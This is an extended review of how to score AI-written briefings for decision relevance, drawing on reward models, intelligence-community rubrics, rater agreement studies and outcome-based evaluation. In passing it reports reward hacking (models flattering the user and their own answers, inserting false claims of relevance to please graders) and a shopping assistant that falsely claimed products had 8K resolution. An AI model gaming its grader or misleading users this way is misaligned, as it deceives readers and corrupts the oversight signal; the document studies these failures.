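Raters who aren't told the decision will each imagine some purpose, so their ratings won't be neutral. As Pitis and colleagues explain, standard reward models then combine these purposes in a way that resembles counting votes. Suppose 60% of raters imagine the parapet decision, for which the lorry story is worth 0.5, and 40% imagine tonight's closure, for which the gauge result is worth 5.3. If every rater picks the more useful fact, the story gets the higher reward, because the vote ignores how much each group stands to lose. Averaged over both groups, though, the story is worth only 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, while the gauge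 result is worth 0.4 × 5.3 = 2.1.

Developers could instead have raters judge the drafts once for each decision, with a separate statement each time, and then weight the results by the stakes of each decision. This would cost more because each additional decision needs its own ratings, but some research on robots suggests a way to need fewer. *Context Matters* (Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu, 2025) points out that a hot stove changes how much a robot's distance from the stove matters, but not the owner's preference for safety over efficiency. By learning the preference and the effect of context separately, the paper's method needed a tenth as many comparisons in simulations. A briefing system could perhaps learn once that a minister cares about lives and traffic, then use each decision statement to work out which facts affect those two concerns.

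Sometimes it is better to write two briefings, because the council doesn't need the page written for the minister. Writing a second version used to take a lot of work, but a language model can produce one in seconds.

### The warning nobody asked for

Suppose closing the bridge would send lorries over a smaller one that can't carry their weight. That makes closing the bridge more dangerous, so it matters tonight, but a rater who took the statement literally would mark it as irrelevant because the statement mentions only the girder. The same rater would reject a report that the fire alarms in a road tunnel have failed, which the minister needs to know before morning even though it has nothing to do with the bridge.

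This is the most serious objection, because it applies even when everyone is honest and careful. The person who writes the statement decides in advance what might matter, and can't anticipate surprises. Automated judges may make this worse by applying the list mechanically, which would give no credit for the tunnel. In Malaviya and colleagues' experiment, automated judges without context called between 6% and 8% of comparisons a tie. With a list to check, they called fewer than 1% a tie, while people mostly declared more ties than before. The researchers suggest that the automated judges exaggerated small differences in how many requirements each answer met.

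Two changes to the statement would help. The fourth line should cover anything that affects the cost of either option, which would include the weak second bridge. A fifth line could ask for one warning outside the decision, if the minister might have to act on it before morning. Without the limit of one, this line would fill up with trivia, because writers have good reason to warn too much. Kerbel and Olcott describe a late talk in which Sherman Kent, who founded the CIA's tradition of analysis, observed that analysts lose little by raising a possible danger, while policymakers bear the burden of any response, even if they only call a meeting.

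It could also attract frightening stories. Requiring the warning to name an action should exclude the story about the lorry driver, since there is no action to take tonight about an accident in 1987.

### A false "so what"

A writer who knows what raters want can fake it. Draft A could end: "The 1987 accident shows how dangerous this bridge can be, which should weigh heavily in tonight's decision." The sentence is false, but it mentions the decision, sounds sensible and gives the rater a reason to approve of the story. Raters who missed most of the errors in confidently written text could easily miss this one. Training would then favour drafts that attach such sentences to vivid details. The reader would be worse off than with the plain anecdote, because the briefing now presents it as a reason to act.

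Readers want writers to explain the consequences. In *LLMs, You Can Evaluate It!* (2026), staff who deal with cyberattacks complained that many reports only listed facts, and they wanted reports to separate urgent actions from optional ones. Banning such explanations would therefore remove useful information.

The explanation should be specific enough to check. For example, the writer could be required to say whether a fact makes a crack more or less likely, and why. "The alarm did not sound, and it usually does when a girder is cracked" would pass, but "The bridge has a dangerous history" would not, because it doesn't connect the accident to the girder. This works only if the rater can see the source. A draft that leaves out the ice could suggest that the deck had failed under the lorry, and a rater without the source couldn't tell that this was misleading.

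### How close should the writer be to the reader's aims?

A writer who knows the minister's decision may also know which answer he would prefer. In his 1949 book on strategic intelligence, Kent argued for keeping analysts at a distance from policymakers, and warned that intelligence could otherwise become "knowledge to further aims of state policy". The political scientist Willmoore Kendall objected in a review of the book that intelligence should help political leaders achieve their aims, which requires knowing what those aims are. Kent had himself seen the drawback of distance in 1948, when he told the head of the CIA that its reporting office was likely to suffer from a lack of "close, confidential, and friendly guidance", and proposed sending one of its officers to staff discussions at the National Security Council.

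Kerbel and Olcott want much closer contact, with analysts asking "What do you want to accomplish?" instead of "What do you want to know?" As an example, they retell a story from Thomas Fingar, then an intelligence official at the State Department. He had just briefed Madeleine Albright, the secretary of state, when she asked what she should do. He said that he didn't do policy. She replied that she didn't do analysis, and asked again. After objecting that he didn't know enough about her aims, he suggested a course of action. A decision statement would have given him some of the missing information about her aims.

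Their proposal asks for more than a decision statement. Analysts would also have to accept the policymaker's goal as legitimate and argue mainly about how to reach it. Those who can't may have to give up their access to that policymaker. The article makes a good case that keeping analysts distant from policymakers wastes effort, quoting official reviews from 1966 to 1996, but it offers little evidence that closer contact would leave analysts' judgement intact. The pressure on analysts can also be hostile. Curlee (2026), in *What They Want to Hear*, argues that US intelligence officers are learning to keep quiet from firings and cancelled security clearances.

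Ratings can put similar pressure on an AI system, though the evidence suggests it is often mild. In one of three collections of human preferences that Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined, the answer people preferred was more agreeable than its rival in 36% of comparisons and less agreeable in 25%. In another, which sampled people in five countries to capture diverse values, the figures were 16% and 14%. A minister rating briefings on his own policies might prefer agreement more strongly than either group, which is a reason to have other people rate them.

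The statement should therefore give the options without revealing which one the minister favours. He can still influence the result through the costs. If his office puts the cost of closing at 70 instead of 10, closing the bridge wouldn't be justified even if the alarm sounded, and a conscientious rater would reward a draft that left the gauge out. Someone outside the minister's office should check those costs before any rater sees them.

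## Do written standards and rubrics make raters score relevance?

A decision statement names the choice, but it doesn't specify how much weight raters should give relevance compared with clarity, sourcing or good prose. A rubric, a written list of criteria for scoring a text, can specify those weights. US intelligence agencies have had an official rubric since 2007. Most of the evidence about it concerns reports written by people, and that evidence covers ratings more often than decisions.

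### The nine US standards

After the September 11 attacks and the errors over Iraq, Congress required the agencies to adopt standards for good analysis. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the agencies, set them out in a directive and rewrote it eight years later. The current text is ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), better known as Intelligence Community Directive 203. It requires analysis to be objective, politically independent, timely and based on all available sources. Each report must also meet nine standards of craft:

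1. Describe the quality and credibility of its sources and methods.
2. Express and explain the uncertainty in its main judgements.
3. Separate the underlying intelligence from the analyst's assumptions and judgements.
4. Analyse alternatives.
5. Demonstrate relevance to the customer and address implications.
6. Argue clearly and logically.
7. Explain whether its judgements have changed.
8. Make accurate judgements.
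9. Use effective visual material where appropriate.

Under the fifth standard, a report should cover issues relevant to its customers, the officials who read it, and explain what the information implies. It should add value by addressing "prospects, context, threats, or factors affecting opportunities for action". The last phrase comes close to decision relevance and fits the silent gauge well. But the word "or" lets a writer meet the standard with context alone. An old bridge is certainly relevant to a transport minister, and the lorry driver's escape could pass as context or even as a threat.

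Parts of the second, third and fourth standards are more demanding. Under them, analysts should identify indicators that would change a judgement, its uncertainty or the likelihood of an alternative. An analyst who followed them would write that a crack would be more likely if the alarm went off, and would then have an obvious reason to report that it had not gone off. But these indicators relate to the analyst's judgement, not to the reader's choice. They would be the same even if closing the bridge cost so little that the minister should close it whatever the gauge showed.

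The directive gives much more guidance on what to include than on what to leave out. Its clearest rule on exclusion is that analysts should include personal information only when it serves a specific analytic purpose. An editor applying that rule would delete the lorry driver's name but could keep the account of his escape.

Since 2015, ODNI has amended the directive to require annual training in the standards and to give more independence to the official who handles complaints about biased analysis. Neither change concerns relevance. In a companion directive, *Maximizing the Utility of Analytic Products* (2017), ODNI tells agencies to "aggressively seek insight into customer requirements" and to ask customers for feedback. Learning the requirements would help in the same way as a decision statement. Feedback is riskier because it could repeat the daily brief's feedback loop, in which one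 reader's interest increased the coverage that everyone saw.

Newer rules on AI mostly extend the old standards, so an AI draft faces the same loose test of relevance as a human one. ODNI's directive *Artificial Intelligence* (January 2025) requires agencies to design AI, where relevant, so that staff can comply with Directive 203. Staff remain accountable for analysis they base on AI, and agencies should tell recipients when AI produced or substantially influenced the material, unless secrecy prevents it. Federal News Network reports that another new standard covers how analysts cite public and commercial information, including AI-powered services.

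### How far trained raters agree

Agencies must regularly review their reports against Directive 203, so it matters whether two reviewers would give the same report the same score. In *Better Together*, Marcoci, Burgman and colleagues (2019) tested this with 15 people who had, or were studying for, research degrees in the humanities. All had marked essays before, but none was an intelligence analyst.

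The raters spent two hours learning ODNI's detailed rating scale. They practised on sample reports and discussed their differences until they seemed to interpret the scale the same way. Each rater then scored the same 64 reports about four invented intelligence problems over four working days. The researchers left out the standard on changed judgements because there were no earlier reports to compare them with.

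Agreement, on a scale from 0 to 1, is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between reports rather than between raters. The researchers calculated it for single raters and for the average scores of groups.

| Raters whose scores are averaged | Agreement | Usual description |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37 | Poor |
| 2 | 0.50 | Fair |
| 3 | 0.61 | Good |
| 6 | 0.77 | Excellent |
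| 15 | 0.90 | Excellent |

With one rater, nearly two-thirds of the variation had nothing to do with which report was better. Averaging helps because one rater's harshness partly offsets another's generosity. A standard formula in psychology predicts the gain from the agreement of a single rater, r, and the number of raters, k:

Agreement of the average = k × r/(1 + (k − 1) × r)

For three raters, the Spearman-Brown formula gives a reliability of 3 × 0.37/(1 + 2 × 0.37), or 0.64, close to the 0.61 that Marcoci and colleagues measured. They recommend at least three raters per report. More may be needed, because the estimate for three could plausibly be anywhere from 0.42 to 0.80, and real intelligence problems are messier than the ones tested. Dropping one bad criterion, the standard on visual material, raised the figure for three raters to 0.76, which helped almost as much as doubling the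 number of raters.

Relevance was no easier to score than the other criteria. Agreement between single raters was poor to fair on every criterion, and on relevance it was excellent only when the scores of all 15 raters were averaged. A developer who pays one person to score each AI briefing for relevance should expect very noisy scores.

Consistent scores can still be wrong. One rater complained that a report scored very highly because it presented a clear message, although it "wasn't addressing the question at all". The rating scale doesn't specify how to combine the marks, and adding them makes it easy for an irrelevant report to score highly. If each of nine standards is worth up to 3 points, a report with full marks on eight and none for relevance gets 24 out of 27, or 89%.

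Raters also felt that the scale gave marks for including a feature, such as headings that separated evidence from judgement, even when the writer had used it badly. The criterion for accurate judgements has the same weakness. Its three grades, "unclear", "conditioned" and "unconditioned", describe how a judgement is worded, so a confident mistake could earn the top grade.

It is also unclear whether following the standards improves analysis. Mandel and Tetlock (2018) argue in *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence* that the profession's norms came from the common sense of prominent insiders, without systematic testing, and may sometimes lower the quality of reports. For example, an analyst who must show "context" to a reviewer has a reason to find a use for everything in the file, as Tetlock's students did when they expected an interview.

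### Scoring AI systems by the same standards

Blasch, Sung and Nguyen (2021), in *Multisource AI Scorecard Table for System Evaluation*, adapted the nine standards to AI systems, scoring each from 0 (poor) to 3 (excellent). To illustrate the scorecard, they scored three existing intelligence tools themselves. A tool that matches chat messages to objects in surveillance video got 2 for relevance because its designers had built it for a specific user need. A larger system got 3 because it was tailored to users' needs. By that reasoning, a briefing tool built for ministers would get at least 2 for relevance, whatever it wrote about the bridge.

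Their version of the relevance standard also rewards novelty, because it asks for information "beyond what is generally known", a condition that Directive 203 doesn't contain. The silent gauge would meet this condition, but so would the colour-changing paint.

Later research tested whether systems that do well on the scorecard help the people who use them. In *Evaluating Trustworthiness of AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems* (Salehi, Ba and colleagues, 2023), 23 intelligence analysts from the US Department of Homeland Security had about an hour to find the cause of a terrorist threat in an invented city. They used a tool that summarised and grouped news stories and other documents, then wrote a 250-word report. The documents included red herrings that formed plausible stories of their own, so the task is unusually close to the lorry problem.

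Eleven analysts used a version designed to score well, with extras such as access to the original documents, and 12 used a plainer one. The richer version scored 27.8 out of 36 overall and the plainer one 19.9, but their relevance scores were almost identical, at 3.18 and 3.17 out of 4. When four researchers compared the analysts' reports with the true answer, users of the richer version did slightly worse (2.82 against 3.33). With groups this small, that difference could easily be chance.

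The same researchers asked 146 airport security officers to judge whether pairs of photographs showed the same person, with advice from an AI system. Here the richer version did raise the relevance score, from 2.34 to 3.00. Accuracy rose only from 75% to 77%, which could be chance. People can therefore rate a system as much more relevant to their work without making noticeably better decisions with it. Participants in both experiments rated a tool rather than a text, so the results apply only loosely to briefings.

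The scorecard totals also correlated positively with trust. Among the intelligence analysts, the two measures shared about 60% of their variation. Good features may lead people to trust a tool, or people who already trust a tool may score it higher on everything, much as the blog readers gave lower scores to a layout that had hardly changed.

SmartBook, which Reddy and colleagues introduced in 2023, came closer to scoring the text itself. It generated questions and drafted situation reports around them from news coverage, with the war in Ukraine as a test case. Evaluators judged that over 80% of the questions sought strategic information. The evaluation involved no decision, so this figure measures general importance rather than relevance, and a question about the national repair backlog would also count as strategic.

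### Criteria from people who use the reports

Directive 203 has to suit every kind of intelligence report. A rubric for one kind of document can be more specific about what its readers do next. *LLMs, You Can Evaluate It!* built one for the reports that security teams write when software flags a possible cyberattack. The researchers drew on 13 public guidelines and interviews with 15 practitioners from eight organisations, and arrived at 11 criteria. Four of them concern decisions:

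- a clear and persuasive conclusion
- concrete next steps in order of priority
- the effect on the customer's business
- content and detail that suit the reader's role

The list also includes fuller context and technical depth, but only as aids to interpreting the alert. One practitioner said that a machine's role can completely change what an alert means.

The researchers turned the criteria into a checklist and had language models apply it to 40 real reports and ten AI-written ones. In their full method, a model scores each item quickly, scores it again after breaking it into specific things to check, and then reconciles the two results. With GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, the full method's scores had a correlation of 0.64 with human scores. A quick pass with the same checklist reached 0.63, so the extra steps hardly changed which items the model rated higher. But the extra steps brought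 its scores closer to the human ones, because the quick pass produced scores that were too high.

A second test is more useful for briefings. The researchers damaged good reports in subtle ways and checked whether the model's comments identified the damage. They mostly removed material, such as the reasons for a conclusion, the comparison that supported it or the next steps. The full method caught 38 of 44 defects at least partly, and the quick pass caught 31. This is encouraging because raters find omissions hardest to see. It suggests that an automated judge with the right checklist could detect that a bridge briefing gives no evidence on the girder's condition.

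None of the planted defects was an irrelevant addition, so the test can't show whether the checklist would catch the lorry story. A practitioner who reviewed the model's comments said it sometimes overemphasised minor issues. The three reviewers rated the full method higher than the quick pass on usefulness but slightly lower on accuracy, at 3.67 against 4.00 out of 5.

A text can satisfy a checklist without serving the checklist's purpose, as one mistake by the quick pass shows. A report had to explain why an alert had gone off. It described the devices involved and their known weaknesses but never gave the cause. The model still marked the item as sufficiently covered, mainly because the report included those details.

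### Rubrics as training rewards

That kind of mistake matters more when the rubric supplies the training signal. Instead of a reward model trained on raters' choices, developers can use a list of criteria written for each request by an expert or another model. An automated judge checks which criteria a draft meets, and the reward is the combined weight of those criteria divided by the combined weight of all the criteria.

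Here is a possible rubric for Draft A, the one with the lorry accident, and Draft B, the one with the silent alarm.

| Criterion | Weight | Draft A | Draft B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions the suspected crack | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| Reports the latest monitoring of the girder | 3 | No | Yes |
| Explains what the evidence means for tonight's decision | 2 | No | No |
| Gives useful background | 1 | Yes | No |

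Draft A scores 3/8, or 0.38, and Draft B scores 5/8, or 0.63. With β = 0.1, ideal tuning would multiply the odds of Draft B relative to Draft A by exp(0.25/0.1), or about 12. This result depends on the rubric's writer having thought of the second criterion. If the writer didn't know that the girder had a gauge and left that criterion out, Draft A would score 0.6 and Draft B 0.4, and the same tuning would favour the draft with the lorry.

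A draft could earn points on the third criterion by making a false claim of relevance. If Draft A falsely linked the accident to tonight's decision, a careless judge would give it the two points for explaining the evidence, and it would tie with Draft B at 0.63. Under the rubric without the monitoring line, Draft A would get a perfect score.

Results from real training are promising but inconclusive. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal and colleagues (2025) trained models on medical and scientific questions. On a test of health advice, their best method scored more than a quarter higher than training on a judge's single overall score. That test is also scored with rubrics, written by doctors, so part of the gain may come from learning to satisfy rubrics in general. In *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that their models were getting undeserved rewards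 by complimenting the user's question and praising their own answers, and had to add a rubric against both habits.

In principle, a rubric should make style matter less, because a lively sentence earns no points unless it meets a criterion. The checklist in Malaviya and colleagues' experiment may have had that effect on raters, but no known study has checked whether training on rubrics makes a model drop vivid but irrelevant details.

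With a fixed rubric, a model as responsive to its grader as the late version of o3 could also learn to write the phrases that a judge accepts as evidence of relevance. Developers can rewrite the criteria once they notice new tricks, but a plausible sentence about tonight's decision is much harder to recognize as a trick than a compliment is.

### An overall score, a relevance item or a charge per sentence

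Developers could go further and have raters deduct a point for every sentence that couldn't change the reader's choice. The rater would imagine deleting the sentence, then imagine finding it false, and deduct the point if the reader's best option stayed the same in both cases. Nobody appears to have tested such a rule on briefings. The table gives the likely results for four faults, based on the evidence on raters and how each method works.

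| Fault in the briefing | Overall score | Relevance item in a rubric | Charge per sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds the lorry story | May reward it | Deducts a little | Catches it |
| Leaves out the gauge result | Usually misses it | Catches it if the rater knows to look | Misses it |
| Ties the lorry story to the decision with a false claim | May reward it | May reward it | Catches it only if the rater checks the claim |
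| Leaves out the failed fire alarms in the tunnel | Misses it | Misses it | Encourages it |

The one advantage of an overall score is that a rater can respond to a fault that nobody listed. An experienced official might feel that a draft was missing something and mark it down, but hurried raters who don't know the decision are unlikely to do that.

A relevance item makes the rater consider relevance separately, but scores on the other items can easily outweigh it. Developers could fix this by making relevance a requirement, so that a draft that fails it gets no credit for clarity or sourcing. They would then need several raters or a very good judge, since one rater's error could disqualify a useful draft.

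The penalty is the only one of the three that targets padding directly, and it treats the dull backlog and the dramatic escape alike. But a blank page avoids it entirely, so developers would also have to reward the facts that the minister needs. That requires the same knowledge of the decision as writing a good rubric.

Testing each sentence alone also fails when facts matter only in combination. One clean accident record lowers the chance of a crack only to about 8%, still above the 5% threshold for closing the bridge. But if the file has three independent clean records of that strength, two together lower the chance to 5.9% and all three lower it to 4.5%, so the bridge should stay open. A rater who tested each sentence alone would penalize all three, and a model trained on those scores would learn to delete the whole case for keeping the bridge open. Testing every combination isn't practical,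 since a 20-sentence briefing has more than a million.

Some sentences are useful only because they clarify another. The minister may not know what a strain gauge is, and the line that explains it couldn't change his choice by itself. A sensible rule wouldn't penalize such lines, or caveats that affect how confident he should be. It would also penalize each irrelevant fact rather than each irrelevant sentence. Otherwise a model could avoid the penalty by putting an irrelevant fact in a relevant sentence, such as by writing that the alarm stayed silent "on the bridge where a lorry once hung over the river".

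The penalty would also apply to a lively opening that gets the minister to read the briefing, because a score based only on the text can't account for the readers it attracts.

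## Can a briefing be scored by the decisions it leads to?

A score based on readers' decisions could give a lively opening credit for the readers it attracts, as long as they were free to stop reading. Testers would give people only the briefing, let them choose, and score the choice, without asking which draft they liked. Draft A, with the lorry accident, gives a sensible minister no reason to change his mind, so he closes the bridge at a loss of 10. Draft B, with the silent alarm, leads him to keep it open at an expected loss of 2.7, so it scores better by 7.3.

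*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) rates this kind of extrinsic evaluation very high for both validity and cost, and expects it to take months. The guide recommends cheap scores of the text itself for daily development and extrinsic tests for the final check. This approach works only if the two kinds of score roughly agree.

Researchers on AI for intelligence work have hardly begun to measure its effect on decisions. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (Palmieri, Ghanem and colleagues, 2026) reviews 74 studies, mostly of AI systems that gather or analyse public information. None tested whether AI support made decisions faster, more accurate or better calibrated, meaning that people's confidence matched the evidence. Fourteen dealt mainly with collecting information and only four with supporting decisions. The reviewers picked the studies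 by expert judgement, so they may have missed some. The experiment by Salehi and colleagues with Homeland Security analysts came close to doing so, but it scored the analysts' reports rather than decisions based on them. The best evidence therefore comes from studies of restaurants, news articles, shares and shopping.

### Picking sentences for a decision

A summary of medical notes for judging the risk of pancreatic cancer can leave out a knee injury, but it may need the patient's smoking history, even though the notes on smoking never mention the pancreas. Hsu and Tan (2021) use this example in *Decision-Focused Summarization* to introduce a method that selects sentences for a particular decision. They tested it by predicting a restaurant's average rating after 50 reviews from the text of its first ten.

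The method has four steps:

1. Train a model on about 11,600 restaurants to predict the later rating from the first ten reviews.
2. Have the model make a prediction from all ten reviews of a new restaurant, and another from each sentence alone.
3. Build the summary one sentence at a time, adding whichever sentence gives the lowest loss. (In practice, the program keeps the four best partial summaries at each step.)
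4. Stop when the summary passes 50 tokens.

The loss has three parts:

Loss = a × log|f(summary) − f(full text)| + b × log(W) + c × R

f is the model's prediction, so the first part is low when the summary leads to the same prediction as the full text. W is the distance between the distribution of predictions from the summary's sentences and the distribution from all the sentences. It is low when a restaurant with mixed reviews gets a mixed summary. R measures repetition by adding up each summary sentence's similarity to the other summary sentence most like it. The weights a, b and c set the importance of each part.

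For the bridge, f would be the chance of a crack. That chance is 1.4% based on the full file and 10% based on Draft A, a gap of 8.6 points. Draft B eliminates that gap. The program would therefore choose the sentence about the alarm, and its dullness doesn't affect the calculation.

The first part of the loss can fail when evidence cancels out. Suppose the file contained one fact that raised the chance of a crack and another that brought it back to 10%. A summary that left out both facts and told only the lorry story would lead to the same prediction as the full file, so it would get a perfect score on that part. W partly guards against this, because it favours including both facts.

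The model's predictions from the summaries were nearly as accurate as its predictions from all ten reviews. The summaries helped people much less. Hsu and Tan showed online workers pairs of restaurants in the same city with equal early ratings, and asked which would be rated higher after 50 reviews. The later ratings always differed by at least one star. The table shows how often people and the model chose correctly from each kind of summary.

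| Sentences in the summary | People | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen for the decision | 54.7% | 85.5% |
| Chosen at random | 50.7% | 58.0% |
| Chosen by a standard summariser | 49.7% | 66.0% |
| Chosen to explain the model's prediction | 48.8% | 59.0% |

Each figure for people comes from 600 guesses. Only the decision-focused summaries led to guesses that beat a coin toss by more than luck would explain, and their lead of four points over random sentences could be luck. The readers' opinions did not match their results. Sixteen strongly agreed that the summaries chosen to explain the model's prediction were useful, and 12 said the same of the decision-focused ones.

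The model had learned from thousands of restaurants, while the workers had seen one worked example. So a summary can contain information that a trained model can use but a person can't. The minister has the same problem if Draft B doesn't mention that the alarm usually sounds when a girder is cracked. The method also requires thousands of past cases with known results, which a highways agency might have for bridges but no cabinet has for wars.

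### Useful for which task?

A summary that helps with one task may be poor for another. In *Is Summary Useful or Not?*, Pu, Gao and Wan (2023) had graduate students answer questions about news articles, choose subject tags for them, and judge how similar two articles were. The students worked from the full article, a human summary or one of eight automatic summaries.

Summaries cut the time students spent on questions by about 60%, but when the questions came from the full article, the share of exactly correct answers fell from 51% to 24%. For tagging, students with summaries needed 30 seconds instead of 73 and did about equally well (89% against 88%). With human summaries they scored 91%, slightly better than with full articles. Students tended to give longer texts too many tags, so some of the extra material may have misled them.

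The best system also changed with the task. Summaries by GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, ranked second for tagging but second to last for answering questions, because they gave the gist but left out names, dates and numbers. The minister would learn from such a briefing on the bridge that engineers were worried and monitoring the situation, but not the specifics.

Pu and colleagues then compared these results with 14 automatic text scores. The single-word form of ROUGE had a correlation of 0.89 with exact answers to questions from the full article, but only 0.51 with correct tags. The comparison covered only eight automatic systems, so any correlation below about 0.7 could be chance. Text scores may therefore be a fair substitute for extrinsic tests when readers must find details, but a doubtful one when they must make an overall judgement, and the minister has to do both.

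### Trading on the text alone

Share trading suits this kind of test because the results are known within a day. Huang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Decision-Oriented Text Evaluation*, collected 30 days of reports on the Taiwanese stock market from financial news channels. Morning briefs summarised the previous session and overnight news, while closing reports interpreted the day's trading and previewed the next session.

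GPT-4o wrote competing versions of both. About 2,400 news articles appeared each day, too many for the model to read at once, so the researchers selected companies in two ways. One version covered the shares with the largest price swings, trading volumes and net buying by institutions, and the other covered the companies that the journalists had mentioned.

Three language models and three people with two to seven years' investing experience then acted as investors. Each read one report, without looking anything up, and listed any shares they expected to rise or fall. A pick to buy was correct if the share rose more than 0.55%, and a pick to sell if it fell more than 0.50%. Morning picks were judged when the market closed that day, and closing picks when it opened the next day. The people could earn bonuses for beating the models and each other.

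The table gives the average accuracy of the three investors in each group.

| Report and reader | Journalists' text | AI text, most active shares | AI text, journalists' companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morning, people | 36.9% | 45.8% | 45.7% |
| Morning, models | 42.0% | 45.2% | 44.5% |
| Closing, people | 46.9% | 57.8% | 54.8% |
| Closing, models | 61.9% | 55.6% | 57.8% |

In 11 of 12 comparisons, an investor did better with an AI version of the morning brief than with the journalists' text. This is the strongest result, but shares tend to move together on a given day, so the picks from the 30 days are not fully independent evidence. The 57.8% for closing reports is much weaker evidence because it depends on one person, who scored 75% with that version. The other two averaged 49.2% with both that version and the journalists' text.

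Huang and colleagues conclude that an expert's choice of companies consistently improves accuracy. The averages don't support "consistently", since people did about equally well in the morning whether the companies came from journalists or from a ranking of market activity. Choosing the most active shares is a little like choosing the most striking facts, but those shares are volatile, so they are also relevant to someone looking for a price movement. The experiment therefore can't show whether striking material displaces useful material.

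The researchers report the percentage of correct picks but not the returns, so their results also can't show who made money. A stock that gained 0.6% counts the same as one that gained 6%. In the bridge example, the same scoring would treat closing the bridge needlessly, a loss of 10, and keeping it open with a cracked girder, a loss of 200, as equally bad mistakes.

Investors could also decline to trade, so accuracy depends on how much a text encourages people to act. The models averaged 13.2 purchases after the journalists' morning briefs and 3.9 after the AI briefs on active shares. A text that prompts two safe picks can score higher than one that supports 20 reasonable ones. Ministers rarely have the option to abstain, because if they do nothing about the bridge, it stays open.

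The abstract says that teams of people and models did significantly better than either alone, but the results cover only individual investors. The abstract of a later version, *From Similarity to Consequences*, keeps the finding about morning briefs and doesn't mention teams.

### Do text scores agree with the trades?

Huang and colleagues argue that standard text scores are a poor guide to decisions, but they didn't calculate how closely the scores and decisions agreed. A competition held the same year allows a rough estimate. *Earnings2Insights* (Takayanagi, Goldsack and colleagues, 2025) reports that 12 teams built AI systems to write investment reports from 64 earnings calls, in which company executives discuss their results with analysts. The organisers recruited 192 people online to read the reports and choose whether to buy, sell or stay neutral. These readers also rated each report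 for clarity, logic, persuasiveness, readability and usefulness, and an automated judge scored the same qualities.

Accuracy ranged from 46% to 58%. In the published figures for the 12 systems, accuracy has a correlation of 0.42 with the readers' own ratings and −0.18 with the judge's scores. With so few systems, either correlation could be due to chance. Many of the differences in accuracy are also uncertain, because each system's accuracy was based on at most 192 decisions, which gives a margin of error of about seven points at any one date.

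For individual systems, usefulness ratings and the judge's scores can still differ widely from readers' accuracy. Readers gave the highest usefulness rating, 6.13 out of 7, to a system whose reports they read before being right 52% of the time. The judge preferred another system's reports to professional analysts' in 96% of its comparisons, but readers of those reports were right 47% of the time. The system with the second-highest reader accuracy, 58%, had the judge's lowest average score.

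Huang and colleagues suggest replacing human investors with models, which are cheaper and give more repeatable results. But by their own figures, the journalists' closing reports were the best version for the model investors and the worst for the people, so a developer who used model readers to choose between versions would have picked the one that served people least well. In the restaurant experiment, too, the model did far better than people given the same sentences. Model readers could screen out drafts that omit the alarm, but testing whether a minister would notice it requires human readers.

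### Rating a text after its consequences

An alternative is to keep the raters but have them score the briefing after they see what happened. An immediate rating depends on what the rater expects to happen, and the text can shape that expectation. In *RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation), Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this with shopping assistants.

A shopper could buy one of three products or nothing, and relied on the assistant to learn the products' features. During training, a language model played the shopper. In the ordinary version, it chose between two assistants' services right after the conversation. In the hindsight version, it first learned how its purchase had turned out, for example whether the television had the 8K resolution it needed. Ordinary training made shoppers more satisfied but their purchases worse. In one case, the assistant claimed that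 two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did.

The researchers then had 200 people use the two kinds of assistant. A choice scored −1 for a product that failed the shopper's requirement, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for the cheapest suitable product.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
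| Satisfaction after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the choice | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regretted the choice | 64% | 23% |

Immediate ratings did not distinguish an assistant that helped people from one that misled them, which is strong evidence that the timing of a rating can change what a model learns. But the fault there was lying about a product, which becomes obvious once the outcome is known. The lorry story, by contrast, is true, so a rater who read Draft A, closed the bridge and then learned that the bridge was sound might blame bad luck, unless someone also told him that the file mentioned a silent alarm.

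The experiment also shows how people can fail to notice what they lose by being cautious. Shoppers who bought nothing received no further information, so they never learned whether they had missed a good product. Similarly, a briefing that frightened ministers into closing safe bridges could keep its good ratings. Showing raters the result of both options would help.

In training, a language model simulated the outcomes by guessing what would happen. Liang and colleagues argue that the simulator needn't be accurate as long as its errors don't depend on what the assistant wrote. A simulator that exaggerated the danger of every bridge would still train the model to be too cautious, but the model couldn't improve its score by making a particular bridge sound safer than it was.

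Evaluators can sometimes check a report against a real outcome. *Deep Research for Recommender Systems* (2026) gave its evaluators the item each customer had bought, as a reference for judging a report's accuracy. However, a purchase doesn't show whether the customer was glad of it afterwards.

### Luck, delay and decisions that happen once

Real outcomes can mislead because good choices sometimes turn out badly. On nights when the alarm is silent, the girder is still cracked 1.4% of the time. Suppose a developer compares the two drafts over 20 such nights. Readers of Draft A close the bridge every night and lose 200 in total. Readers of Draft B keep it open and lose 200 each time the girder is cracked. There is a 24% chance of at least one crack in 20 nights, and Draft B, the better briefing, would then look no better than Draft A.

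The usual remedy is to score the expected loss instead of the actual one. *Decision-based Evaluation* (Clements, 2005) describes this approach for economic forecasts. Analysts can judge a forecast by the expected value of the actions people take because of it. Under this approach, Draft B gets its advantage of 7.3 on the first night, whether or not the girder is cracked.

Somebody has to supply the probabilities, and the natural candidate is an expert who has read the whole file. The score is then:

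Cost of relying on the briefing = expected loss of the reader's choice − expected loss of the expert's choice

Under the expert's probabilities, Draft A has a loss of 7.3 and Draft B has a loss of zero. If the two options are almost equally good, the loss is small even when the reader picks the worse one. *When Summaries Distort Decisions* (2026) applies a similar standard to summaries of financial texts, which should preserve the decision that the source implies.

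The expert should judge the case without knowing how it ended. *RSI-Prime* (2026) describes a similar check, in which reviewers examined 400 records of past decisions, each with a verdict on the decision's quality, and had to judge by the information available at the time. They accepted 390 of the verdicts. Accepting a verdict that comes with reasons is easier than reaching one alone, so the result doesn't show that two experts would independently agree about a new case.

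An expert can also be wrong. Before the Iraq war, a briefing that repeated the analysts' mistake would have received full marks under this method. Using several experts who disagree would help, as would checking their probabilities against real outcomes when those are known.

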